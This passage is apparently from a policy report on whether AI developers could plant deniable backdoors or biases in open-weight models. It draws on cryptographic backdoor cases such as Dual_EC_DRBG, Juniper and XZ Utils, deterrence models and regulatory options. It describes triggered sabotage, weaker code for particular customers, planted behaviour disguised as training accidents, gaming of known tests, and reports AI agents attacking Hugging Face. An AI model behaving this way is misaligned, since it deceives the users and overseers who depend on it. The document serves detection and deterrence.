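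Commercial bias may be a more tempting use of a deniable payload than sabotage. Suppose a model recommended its developer's cloud service slightly more often than a neutral adviser would. It wouldn't need to persuade any particular customer, because a small increase in sales across millions of conversations could be worth a great deal. An investigator could measure the bias, but the developer could say, perhaps correctly, that the model had seen that service more often in training.

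## Was intent ever established when flaws were found in other technology products?

Companies and governments faced accusations of hiding backdoors in their products long before open-weight language models existed. In some of those cases, documents later leaked or employees talked, so the cases show what evidence it takes to learn whether a flaw was deliberate.

### Deniability as a design property

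A saboteur who expects someone to find a weakness will want it to look like a mistake. Schneier and colleagues therefore rate sabotaged cryptography on deniability as well as on secrecy and ease of use. They call a weakness plausibly deniable to the extent that people could consider it benign or unintentional after discovering it. Ease of use depends on how much computing and preparation an attack takes. They also rate control, the saboteur's ability to stop others from exploiting the weakness once it is public. The table gives some of their ratings for five real weaknesses, not all of them deliberate.

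| Weakness | Undetectability | Deniability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus Notes, export version | Low | Low | High |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Medium | Low | High |
| Debian random number bug | High | High | Low |
| Heartbleed | High | High | Low |
| Apple "double goto" bug | High | High | Low |

In 2006, a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, disabled two lines of code because a debugging tool had complained about them. The lines supplied most of the randomness for encryption keys. Without them, affected computers picked from only 32,767 possible keys, and nobody noticed for two years. Schneier and colleagues see no reason to think this was anything but an honest mistake, though a saboteur could have given the same explanation. But anyone who learned of the bug could guess the keys. The maker of Lotus Notes, by contrast, openly encrypted part of each key so that only the National Security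 Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, could recover it.

Across all five cases, weaknesses that gave a saboteur more control were harder to deny. A saboteur who wants to be the only one able to exploit a weakness has to build in something like a lock, which programmers rarely do by accident. The pattern partly reflects which examples the researchers chose, since the three deniable weaknesses were probably real accidents.

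### Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers that software uses to make encryption keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the US government, approved it at the NSA's urging. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point. The standard gave a value for Q but did not explain where it came from.

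The generator keeps a secret number *s*, its state. It computes *r* = x(*s*P), where x gives the horizontal coordinate of a point. It then outputs x(*r*Q) with 16 bits removed, and its next state is x(*r*P). An eavesdropper who knows a number *e* for which *e*Q = P can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover *r*Q and multiply it by *e*. Because *e*(*r*Q) = *r*(*e*Q) = *r*P, this gives her the next state, x(*r*P), and she can predict all later output.

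Such a number *e* always exists, but nobody knows a feasible way to calculate it from P and Q alone. But someone who made Q by multiplying P by a number she chose could easily work out *e*. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (2007), Shumow and Ferguson demonstrated the attack with a Q they had made this way. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, because they didn't know how the official Q had been chosen.

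Further analysis of the algorithm could not have shown whether Q was rigged, because an honestly chosen Q and a rigged one are both points on the curve. They differ only in whether somebody kept a secret number.

This is also why experts disagree about how deniable the backdoor was. Schneier and colleagues rate its deniability as low because nobody could give an innocent reason for knowing *e*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, called it unsubtle but deniable, since people could tell themselves that nobody would do such a thing. Green's description fits the years before 2013 better, because the low rating assumes investigators have shown that someone knows *e*, which they couldn't do.

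The NSA offered innocent explanations. When NIST raised the possibility of a backdoor, the agency answered that users could choose their own points, according to Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*. That was a poor answer in practice, because no commercial software was known to have used the procedure for doing so, according to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2015), and government certification required testing against the NSA's points. The NSA also said that it needed the standard for devices it already had. NIST asked whether anyone had corrupted the algorithm and found no evidence of it, but Kostyuk and Landau argue that it should have asked whether anyone *could* have, which would have had a different answer.

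The decisive evidence came from classified memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. In September 2013, Ball, Borger and colleagues reported that the memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. According to one memo, the agency had become the standard's "sole editor," and the NSA privately called the effort to get it adopted "a challenge in finesse." The memos are good evidence because they were written for colleagues, whom the writers had no reason to mislead. Within days of the report, NIST told people to stop using the algorithm, and it withdrew the algorithm the following April.

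Kostyuk and Landau treat the NSA's intent as an established fact, and few cryptographers would disagree. But the agency has never publicly admitted it. In 2021 members of Congress were still asking whether the NSA had known about a backdoor when it submitted the algorithm, according to the Office of Rep. Stephen F. Lynch's *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*. Senior NSA officials had told a Senate office in 2018 that a "lessons learned" report existed. The agency later said it could not find the report, according to Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020).

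### Juniper's ScreenOS

In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. Some of that code let an attacker decrypt customers' VPN connections. ScreenOS used a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which relies on a constant called Q. Juniper had chosen its own value for Q, and in 2012 someone replaced it with a different one.

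*Where Did I Leave My Keys* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) compared dozens of versions of Juniper's ScreenOS released over nearly a decade. Whoever replaced Q in 2012 also changed the expected answer in the software's test of its own random number generator. A typing error would not have done that, so the change was almost certainly deliberate. Juniper could not have discovered it by testing the random numbers, because they look equally random with either Q.

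The researchers were more interested in changes that Juniper's own engineers had apparently made in 2008. One release introduced Dual_EC_DRBG and made three other alterations that the attack needed:

- ScreenOS was supposed to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from eavesdroppers. But the code now shared a loop counter between two routines. One routine set the counter to 32, so the loop that ran the second generator ended before it began.
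- The software had previously restarted the second generator after every 10,000 requests. It now did so at every request, so the faulty counter took effect each time.
- Each connection begins with a random number that anyone on the network can see. Juniper lengthened this from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26, and Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from using more than 20.

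To confirm that the attack worked, they bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q whose secret they knew, and decrypted connections to it.

Each of these changes could have been innocent. The shared counter is so easy to overlook that several experienced researchers missed it even though they knew the routine probably contained a bug. Finding four changes useful to an attacker in one release is much more suspicious, but programmers often rewrite related parts of a program together. Checkoway and colleagues said they could not determine from the released software how Juniper had come to make the changes. They thought Juniper's revision history, bug reports, emails and engineers might provide the answer, but the company declined to give details.

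Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, who said that the Pentagon had insisted on the algorithm and tied some future contracts to it. Juniper's engineers knew that some experts suspected a backdoor, but the company wanted to satisfy a large customer. This explains why Juniper adopted the algorithm, but not why the counter was faulty or the random numbers were longer. Juniper has never said how it generated its own Q, and nobody has publicly shown whether anyone could decrypt the connections between 2008 and 2012.

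Juniper told Congress that it had added the algorithm at a customer's request but did not name the customer. It also said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there, according to SecurityWeek. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) denied deploying backdoors, said it had followed a NIST standard, and blamed the later intrusion on a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit." Bloomberg's sources and an internal document identified the intruders as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence.

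A proven attack by an outsider doesn't clear a developer of everything else in the same product. Juniper could truthfully say that outsiders had tampered with its product, and an AI developer could use the same defense. Most press coverage of Juniper focused on the outsiders, but they weren't responsible for the 2008 changes, which Checkoway and colleagues considered the most consequential.

### Huawei in Britain

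Unlike the investigators of ScreenOS, the British government had a laboratory set up to examine Huawei's products. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, agreed to this in 2010 because of British concerns about its ties to the Chinese state. According to Fortune (2019), Huawei employees at the laboratory helped representatives of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Huawei owned the laboratory, but a separate oversight board that included GCHQ reviewed its work.

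In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, as quoted in Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). It found no material progress on problems it had identified the year before. But it reported that the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The next year's findings were similar. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* says that one serious vulnerability probably arose because Huawei had broken its own secure coding rules. Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it, and the report again did not blame the Chinese state.

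The large number of defects supports the innocent explanation, because a saboteur needs only a few ways in and has no reason to make a whole company's code worse. The judgment is also credible because it came from British intelligence, which had little reason to favor Huawei.

Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) defended the company by quoting the sentence about state interference, but that sentence only states a belief about the defects the center had found. It doesn't rule out a planted flaw that the center missed, and one more flaw would be hard to recognize among so many. Chinese intelligence also might not have needed to plant anything. According to DW, the board warned that a "range of actors" could exploit the defects, and a government that wanted access could have looked for them too.

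There is no public proof that Huawei or the Chinese state planted any of these defects, and the people with the best access thought neither had. An AI developer would be fortunate to get a similar verdict, but it would probably first have to let a suspicious government examine its work for years.

### Contec patient monitors

In January 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported a backdoor in the CMS8000, a bedside monitor made by the Chinese company Contec. The monitor's software contained a fixed internet address belonging to a university with no apparent connection to Contec. The monitor could copy files from a computer at that address and overwrite its own software with them, and it sent patient data to the same address.

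CISA was unconvinced by the obvious innocent explanation, that this was a way to install updates. An ordinary update system checks that a file is genuine and records which version it has installed. This mechanism did neither, so a hospital would not have known what software its monitors were running.

The security firm Claroty examined the same software and concluded that it was more likely an insecure design than a hidden backdoor. Its main evidence was that Contec and companies that resold the monitor under other names had printed the address in their manuals and told hospitals to assign it to the central computer that collects readings from the bedside monitors. The programmers had apparently expected a computer inside the hospital to have this address and hadn't cared that it belonged to someone else on the public internet.

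Claroty's explanation is the better one because the manual gives the address of the collection server, which a spy would be unlikely to publish. But careless design could still send patient data out of a hospital that hadn't set up its network as the manual instructed, so CISA was right to warn about it. CISA showed what the monitor could do, which doesn't establish why Contec made it that way. Neither organization proved what the programmers intended, and the public evidence favors an accident but doesn't settle the question.

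Qwen's attempted upload closely resembles the Contec case, since both involve a Chinese product and an unexplained address. But Contec had explained the address in its customer manual, and no comparable document is public for Qwen's training environments.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in many versions of Linux. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the two latest releases of XZ Utils. They contained a backdoor that would let someone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines.

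The backdoor's author disguised the malicious code as damaged files for testing the compression software. A script extracted it when the software was built. The step that started the extraction was in the release packages but not in the public source code, where other programmers might have seen it.

An account named Jia Tan had prepared both releases. It had contributed useful work for more than two years and gradually gained control of the project. Other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, had pressed the original maintainer to accept help. When the backdoor caused errors in other programs, the Jia Tan account made changes to hide the errors and gave innocent-sounding reasons.

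Freund considered whether someone had broken into an honest programmer's computer. He thought this less likely because the account had been active for several weeks and had been used to discuss the supposed fixes with other developers. The commit history, a dated record of every change to the code and the account that made it, left almost no room for an accident. Someone had hidden a working program in a test file, added a script to extract it and then covered up the resulting errors.

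No one has publicly identified the person or group behind the account, and the record contains only the account's name. The timestamps on its changes mostly suggest an East Asian time zone, and a few suggest Eastern Europe, but a programmer can set a computer's clock to anything. Many observers suspect a government because of the patience involved.

The XZ Utils backdoor was deliberate, but it is not known who was behind it. With an open-weight model, the problem is usually the reverse. If Alibaba's official weights contain a hidden behavior, it is clear that Alibaba published them, but not whether anyone there intended the behavior.

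### How weights differ from software

An investigator could explain what each line of the XZ Utils build script did, but can't do the same with a model's weights. Readable code helps less than it seems to, though, because anyone could read Dual_EC_DRBG and the dispute was about where one number had come from. The origins of a model's billions of weights are equally obscure.

The lack of a revision history is a more serious problem. Checkoway and colleagues could find the replaced Q because little else about the generator had changed between the two versions. Training usually changes numbers throughout a language model, so comparing two releases is unlikely to reveal a single suspicious change. Weights also don't record who changed them or what reason they gave. The Jia Tan account's false explanations were some of the best evidence against it. Any similar evidence about a model would be in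 the developer's private training logs.

One advantage of weights is that an investigator can run them as often as her budget allows. Testing can find some flaws in ordinary software too. According to Checkoway and colleagues, researchers detected the Debian bug by observing the keys that computers produced. But someone without the replaced Q's secret could not have detected the replacement from ScreenOS's output, however much of it they examined. CrowdStrike, by contrast, needed no inside knowledge to show through testing which customers got worse code from DeepSeek-R1.

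Repetition can't establish motive, though. Researchers knew exactly what the Debian bug did to the keys, but this knowledge alone couldn't show why the developer had disabled the two lines.

The software cases also suggest that a flaw is more likely to be deliberate if exploiting it requires a secret. Dual_EC_DRBG, the replaced Q in ScreenOS and the XZ backdoor all required a secret that only the attacker was supposed to have. The flaws in Huawei's equipment and Contec's monitors apparently did not. This fits Schneier and colleagues' observation that control tends to reduce deniability. A model that sabotages code only after it sees a long, meaningless password resembles the deliberate cases, while one that writes careless code for Uyghur customers looks more like the Debian bug. That resemblance doesn't show that the second model's behavior is accidental, because any sabotage that successfully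 imitated a bug would have been recorded as carelessness.

Evidence of intent also took years to emerge when it depended on insiders. Six years passed between Shumow and Ferguson's warning and the leaked memos, and 13 years between Juniper's changes and the employees' account of the Pentagon's demand. The XZ backdoor took only weeks to expose, but its author had worked in a public project whose history anyone could inspect. Most AI developers train their models in private, so an investigator may have to wait for a leak or for a former employee willing to talk.

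## Would a developer be punished without proof of intent?

A developer that plants hidden behavior could lose customers, or a whole country's market, long before anyone proves its intent, because only some of the people who can punish it need proof. Evidence of intent can take years to emerge, as it did with Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Who needs proof?

A US criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt that someone at the developer meant to cause harm. In most civil cases, the accuser only has to show that her account is more likely true than not. If an investigator persuaded a court that there was a 67% chance of planting, the figure from the earlier hypothetical calculation, that would meet the civil standard but not the criminal one.

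A buyer can stop using a model on much weaker evidence than proof of intent. Suppose switching to another model would cost a company $200,000 and sabotage would cost it $10 million. If the company cares only about its expected losses, it should switch once it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 2%. It doesn't have to justify the decision to the developer or hear the developer's defense.

A government can restrict a product without finding anything wrong with it. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that Russian law compels companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' systems. The department considered this an unacceptable risk, however well the software performed.

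### The developer's expected cost

Let *d* be the chance that someone discovers a planted behavior, and *a* the chance that people then believe the developer intended it. Let *L* be the developer's loss if they believe this, and *m* its smaller loss if the excuse holds. The developer's expected cost is

*d*[*aL* + (1 − *a*)*m*]

The table uses invented values to illustrate the formula: *d* = 0.3, *L* = 100 and *m* = 10, in arbitrary units.

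| Chance that people believe it was deliberate (*a*) | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.7 | 21.9 |
| 1 | 30 |

A good excuse cuts the developer's expected loss to a little over a quarter of what it would be if discovery always led to blame. A developer that expected to gain 15 from the hidden behavior would plant it at *a* = 0.2 but not at *a* = 0.7.

The loss from a successful excuse, *m*, matters most when excuses usually work. At *a* = 0.2, raising *m* from 10 to 40 increases the expected loss from 8.4 to 15.6, almost as much as doubling the chance of discovery would. At *a* = 0.7, the same change adds only 2.7. So a regulator who can't establish intent could still deter a good deal of planting by penalizing carelessness heavily.

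The formula treats everyone who might punish the developer as a single audience. But a court, a bank and a hobbyist would each need a different amount of evidence to be convinced, and losing the trust of each would harm the developer differently.

### What a successful excuse still costs

Research on how companies survive scandals gives some idea of *m*. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory holds that the damage to an organization's reputation depends on how responsible people think it is for the crisis. The theory sorts crises into three categories: victim, accidental and preventable (Schneider, Boman and Akin, 2021). People tend to blame a company very little when it is a victim, as when someone tampers with its product. They blame it somewhat more for an accident, such as a technical failure, and much more for a preventable crisis, such as misconduct.

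A developer that blames poisoned web pages or a later modification is presenting itself as a victim, while one that blames training is calling the behavior an accident. But Coombs put harm from avoidable human error in the same category as misconduct. If customers think an ordinary test would have caught the behavior, the developer may lose almost as much as if it had planted it. Coombs also found that people judge a company more harshly if it has had similar crises before, so an excuse that worked after a first incident may fail after a second.

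How much people blame a company also depends on the kind of accident. In an experiment with cases from several industries, Kim and Austin compared two types of crisis that the theory had classed as accidental. People held a company more responsible for a failure of corporate ethics than for a technical error. OpenAI's goblins and DeepSeek-R1's weaker code for Uyghurs may both be training artifacts, but this evidence suggests that people would blame DeepSeek more for the weaker code than OpenAI for the goblins.

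These experiments are a limited guide to hidden behavior because the researchers decide what kind of crisis it is before asking people to react. With an AI model, people would be arguing about what kind of crisis it was. The research also mostly concerns consumers, and a bank that has built its software around a model can't drop it as easily as a shopper can change brands.

A developer that blames training or an outsider also admits to poor testing or unchecked data. It admits almost nothing by blaming a later modification, but if tests of the official weights showed that this was a lie, the developer would have a much harder time convincing people that it had meant no harm.

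### Do customers leave?

Buyers can act on suspicion, but there is little sign that they do. CrowdStrike published its findings about DeepSeek-R1 in November 2025. The following August, KrASIA reported that DeepSeek was the most-used AI model in the world, with 27% of the market, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than a bank would, and DeepSeek might have done even better without the findings. Still, so large a share is hard to explain if customers leave at the first suspicion. Alibaba also suffered no visible loss after Cohere's accusation.

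Customers have reasons to keep using a developer's models even after investigators find hidden behavior in one. Uren (2026) points out in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Chinese open-weight models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved capable at cybersecurity work. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face couldn't use leading American models to analyze the attack because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Pierre Baque, who runs the design software company Neural Concept, told Nikkei Asia that many manufacturers use Chinese models because they don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI with their data. Customers who suspect every supplier may not switch just because investigators have caught theirs.

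Some people who might want to punish a developer can't boycott its model because they don't know they use it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf, for example, have integrated models from the Chinese company Zhipu. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, suggests requiring AI services to disclose where they process and store data, and argues that customers should be able to find out where the underlying model came from. He writes that disclosure "will catch the negligent, not the indifferent," and expects most price-sensitive users to carry on regardless.

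When people stop downloading a free model, its developer may lose paying partners. The license for Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The developer may also lose acceptance overseas, which Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, has said is part of why Chinese companies release open models. That acceptance would be hard to recover after a proven case of sabotage, though these companies have so far kept it through several unproven ones.

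### Deterrence when nobody is sure who did it

The expected-cost formula treats the chance of belief as fixed. But whom people punish affects how often developers, outsiders and accidents cause hidden behavior, and those frequencies affect what people believe after a discovery. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this problem for cyberattacks between states.

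Their mathematical model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and only that attacker knows what a successful attack would be worth to it. The defender then receives a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code. She can perceive an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. She gains from retaliating against the guilty party and loses from retaliating against an innocent one, so she retaliates only when she is confident enough that she has identified the attacker.

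If we measure gains in units of the harm that retaliation does, an attacker strikes when its gain is greater than

Σ [P(*s* | it attacks) − P(*s* | no one attacks)] × *r*(*s*)

Here *s* is a signal, *r*(*s*) is the chance that the defender retaliates against this attacker after seeing it, and the sum runs over all possible signals. The subtraction matters because an attacker might face retaliation by mistake even if it did nothing, and only the extra risk that comes from attacking deters it.

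If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less, so the others attack more too. Similarly, if criminals began poisoning web pages on a large scale, a developer that planted its own backdoor in an AI model could blame them more convincingly.

Baliga and colleagues show that better detection can make matters worse. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but one kind of signal always means that Saudi Arabia attacked. Iran retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. Given the opportunity, Israel attacks 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50% of the time.

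Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. The signal that used to prove Saudi guilt no longer does, so Iran stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because Saudi Arabia now attacks so often, Iran can't be 75% sure that Israel is guilty either. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can. Better detection has raised the overall chance of an attack from 43% to 67%.

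An AI scanner could have the same effect if it found many more backdoors but couldn't tell whether a developer or an outsider had planted them. If outsiders had planted most of the newly found backdoors, each discovery would become weaker evidence against the developer.

Relying too heavily on conclusive evidence can also encourage attacks. In another example, with a single attacker, investigators learn to recognize a piece of code that only the attacker uses, but they find it in only a quarter of its attacks. When they don't find the code, they become more inclined to think there was no attack, and the attacker's rate of attack rises from one in four to one in three. A court or regulator that came to expect a model to recite its planted training examples might similarly become too lenient when a model didn't.

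Defenders still have reason to look for backdoors. Better detection always helps if it also identifies the culprits correctly, and it helps if it doesn't affect how well the defender can tell suspects apart. Reducing false alarms also always helps. For AI, that means reducing training accidents, because a guilty developer will find it harder to claim an accident if fewer innocent models misbehave.

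The comparison with AI has limits. The defender in the model always loses by punishing an innocent party, but a rival company might gain from it, and a customer might lose only the cost of switching. Some of those who punish AI developers may therefore need less confidence in a developer's guilt than the model assumes. Attackers in the model also can't change how informative the signals are, whereas a developer can make planted behavior look like an ordinary mistake and keep its training data secret. An innocent country in the model can't prevent false alarms, but a developer can reduce accidents by testing its AI.

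### When nobody believes the denial

A denial can help even if hardly anyone believes it. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that many famous covert operations were never plausibly deniable. The sponsors of such operations refuse to acknowledge them even though they are plain to see. President Nasser of Egypt, for example, knew enough to send a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s.

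Cormac and Aldrich call this implausible deniability and describe several uses for it. During the Cold War, both sides sometimes kept up a pretense of secrecy because open acknowledgment would have pressured them to escalate. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria, and the lack of official acknowledgment helped defuse a possible crisis. In both cases the denial worked because the other side did not want to respond either.

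Many of the people who could punish an AI developer have reasons not to. A company that has built its products on a cheap Chinese model would want to keep using it, and could defend that choice by saying the hidden behavior was probably an accident. Governments have diplomatic reasons to wait. In August 2026, analysts told Nikkei Asia that Washington was unlikely to act against Chinese models before President Trump met President Xi the following month.

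The comparison is weaker for covert operations meant partly as a message. When Israel bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 and said nothing, it wanted Iran to guess who was responsible. A company that sells AI models would gain nothing if its customers guessed that it had sabotaged them, though a government behind the sabotage might.

Denial may also change how severely people respond rather than whether they respond. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy scenarios that varied in who carried out an attack and by what means. Deniable attacks, such as cyberattacks or attacks by a proxy group, made the cadets more likely to want to escalate but led them to choose less intense responses. This may be partly because a response counted as escalation if it was more intense than the original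 attack, and a mild attack is easier to exceed than a severe one.

Cadets deciding whether to use force are a poor stand-in for officials choosing software. But the finding suggests a flaw in the expected-cost formula, which assumes that a developer suffers the full loss once people believe it is guilty. Officials who don't believe a denial might only remove the model from government computers, even if a confession would have led them to sanction the company. If the denial reduced *L* from 100 to 60 in this way, the expected cost at *a* = 0.7 would fall from 21.9 to 13.5.

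### Restrict by origin, or test every model?

In 2026, American policymakers argued about Chinese AI models without any proven case of a planted backdoor. Those who would restrict models by origin rely on the same reasoning as the Kaspersky ban. Fedasiuk, who opposes an outright ban, notes that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. If that obligation is the reason for a restriction, regulators don't need to find a backdoor. By April 2026, Virginia, Texas and New York had introduced their own bans, and a bill in Congress, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend restrictions to all federal agencies. A January 2025 rule on connected vehicles is a broader precedent than the Kaspersky ban because it covers a whole category of technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

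*Test, Standardize, Restrict* supports restrictions but calls for published evidence first, because a ban without it "looks arbitrary" to businesses and allied governments and helps people who see no danger make their case. The article proposes that the government test Chinese models, turn the tests into standards, and use the results to decide which developers and uses to restrict. Its author, a former State Department official, says the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months.

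The proposed standards would cover backdoors, vulnerability to attack and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, all of which the article calls measurable. Testers can measure vulnerability to a known attack by counting how often the attack works, but they can't measure the absence of a backdoor in the same way, as the failed searches for triggers show. The test for ideological alignment would also exclude most Chinese models, sabotaged or not, because Chinese law requires political controls on what models say. In practice, such a standard might not differ much from a restriction by country of origin.

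*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an earlier article in Just Security, proposes that every capable model, including American ones, pass the same tests before entering the US market. It calls approving American open-weight models while banning Chinese ones a smokescreen for protectionism. It also points out that Beijing could hardly object, since China already screens every model before public release. But the proposed tests concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control, so a model could pass all of them and still write weaker code for one group of customers.

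Companies on both sides of the debate have commercial interests in it. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined 179 AI companies in signing a letter that urged officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and many US companies save money by using such models. Anthropic, which competes with those models, did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights and favors safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, but it also wants measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American ones.

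The case for rejecting a model because of its country of origin is strongest for weapons, power grids and government networks. Even a small chance of sabotage justifies choosing another supplier there, and because tests can't rule out a backdoor, the developer's legal obligations are some of the best information available about whether it might plant one. The case is weaker for ordinary businesses. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and Fedasiuk warns that a broad ban would cover thousands of adapted models whose makers have no connection with Chinese intelligence. These uses are hard to keep separate, though, because code that a startup writes may later reach a defense contractor.

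Much of the threatened punishment also had nothing to do with hidden behavior. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was responding to the accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models when he said in July that sanctions "will be on the table." A developer that faces sanctions for distillation anyway has less reason to fear being sanctioned for sabotage.

### When suspicion is enough

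An honest developer can also suffer losses, because its models sometimes misbehave by accident and people sometimes mistake this for sabotage. By Baliga and colleagues' reasoning, the deterrent is how much more a developer can expect to lose if it plants a behavior than if it doesn't.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone finds a suspicious accident in an honest developer's model and, if so, a 10% chance that people believe it was deliberate. The other figures are the same as before, with *a* = 0.2 for a developer that did plant something.

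| Who suffers the full loss of 100 | Expected cost of planting | Expected cost of not planting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers whose intent people believe in | 8.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Any developer whose model shows hidden behavior | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Every developer from a given country | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Punishing any developer whose model shows hidden behavior deters planting about three times as strongly as punishing only when people believe the behavior was intentional, but it also makes an honest developer's expected loss five times as large. It deters planting only if investigators find accidental hidden behavior less often than planted behavior. If they found something suspicious in 30% of honest developers' models, honest developers and those who plant hidden behavior would both expect to lose 30, and the deterrent would disappear. This is a real possibility because ordinary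 training readily produces strange triggers.

If a government excludes every developer from one country, the exclusion gives those developers no incentive to behave well, because innocent developers are excluded too. It may still be sensible, because it keeps possible backdoors out of important systems, but the developers may go on selling to customers in other countries.

### Shifting the burden of proof

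Some proposals would make the developer show that it had taken care, so that nobody else would have to show what it intended.

One option is to require records. Fedasiuk suggests that the Commerce Department could make platforms such as Hugging Face document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. That would help identify who uploaded a file, but an investigator would need the developer's own training records to learn about intent. Suppose that access to those records raised the chance of recognizing a planted behavior from 20% to 70% and cut the chance of mistaking an accident for planting from 10% to 2%. The expected penalty would be 21.9 for planting and about 1.2 for not planting. The difference of 20.7 is slightly larger than the deterrent from punishing every discovery, and honest developers would face about an eighth of the expected penalty they would face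 under that policy.

Those numbers are optimistic because a guilty developer could disguise its poison and hand over accurate records. A foreign developer could also refuse to hand over records, although refusing would look suspicious if supplying them were a normal condition of sale.

Another proposal would hold developers liable for negligence, whatever they intended. Fedasiuk complains that no regulatory framework assigns responsibility to people who poison models or to the platforms that distribute them. When Pillar Security reported a way of hiding malicious instructions in a type of file used for some 1.5 million models, Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue. Fedasiuk wants Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of models, but leaves open how to divide that liability between platform and developer.

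Liability for negligence would raise *m*. If *m* rose from 10 to 40, the expected cost would be 15.6 for planting and 4.6 for not planting, so the deterrent, which is the difference between them, would grow from 6.5 to 11. Honest developers could lower their expected cost by testing more carefully, which would also make accidents rarer and the accident excuse less believable.

A serious objection to relying on negligence liability is that it could weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that giving a defender a milder way to retaliate can have this effect, because she may use it when she would otherwise have used a harsher one. A regulator with an easy negligence case might settle for a fine and never investigate whether the developer acted intentionally. A government that had ordered the sabotage might decide it was worth the fine. Collecting the fine from a company with no American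 assets would also be difficult, so much of the liability could fall on the American companies that host the models. Fedasiuk himself warns that too much friction could push developers toward hosts that do no screening.

Standard tests before procurement would probably be the easiest change to make. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can't impose its guidelines, but *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how others make them binding. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as advice and is now a condition of defense contracts. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. Private companies are not filling the gap. Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and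 it now warns in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft."

Procurement tests would have to include comparisons like CrowdStrike's, in which the tester changes only the description of the customer. The agency should keep some descriptions secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass. A developer whose model failed would lose the contract, and nobody would have to decide why the model had failed.

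An agency should announce the consequences in advance. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a policy before any attack suffers fewer attacks, but that the best policy isn't always harsher and may be more lenient when the evidence is especially ambiguous. If a model writes measurably weaker code for some customers, for example, the agency could suspend it until the developer fixes the problem. It could reserve permanent exclusion for developers whose records show that they meant to do harm or who refuse to produce their records.
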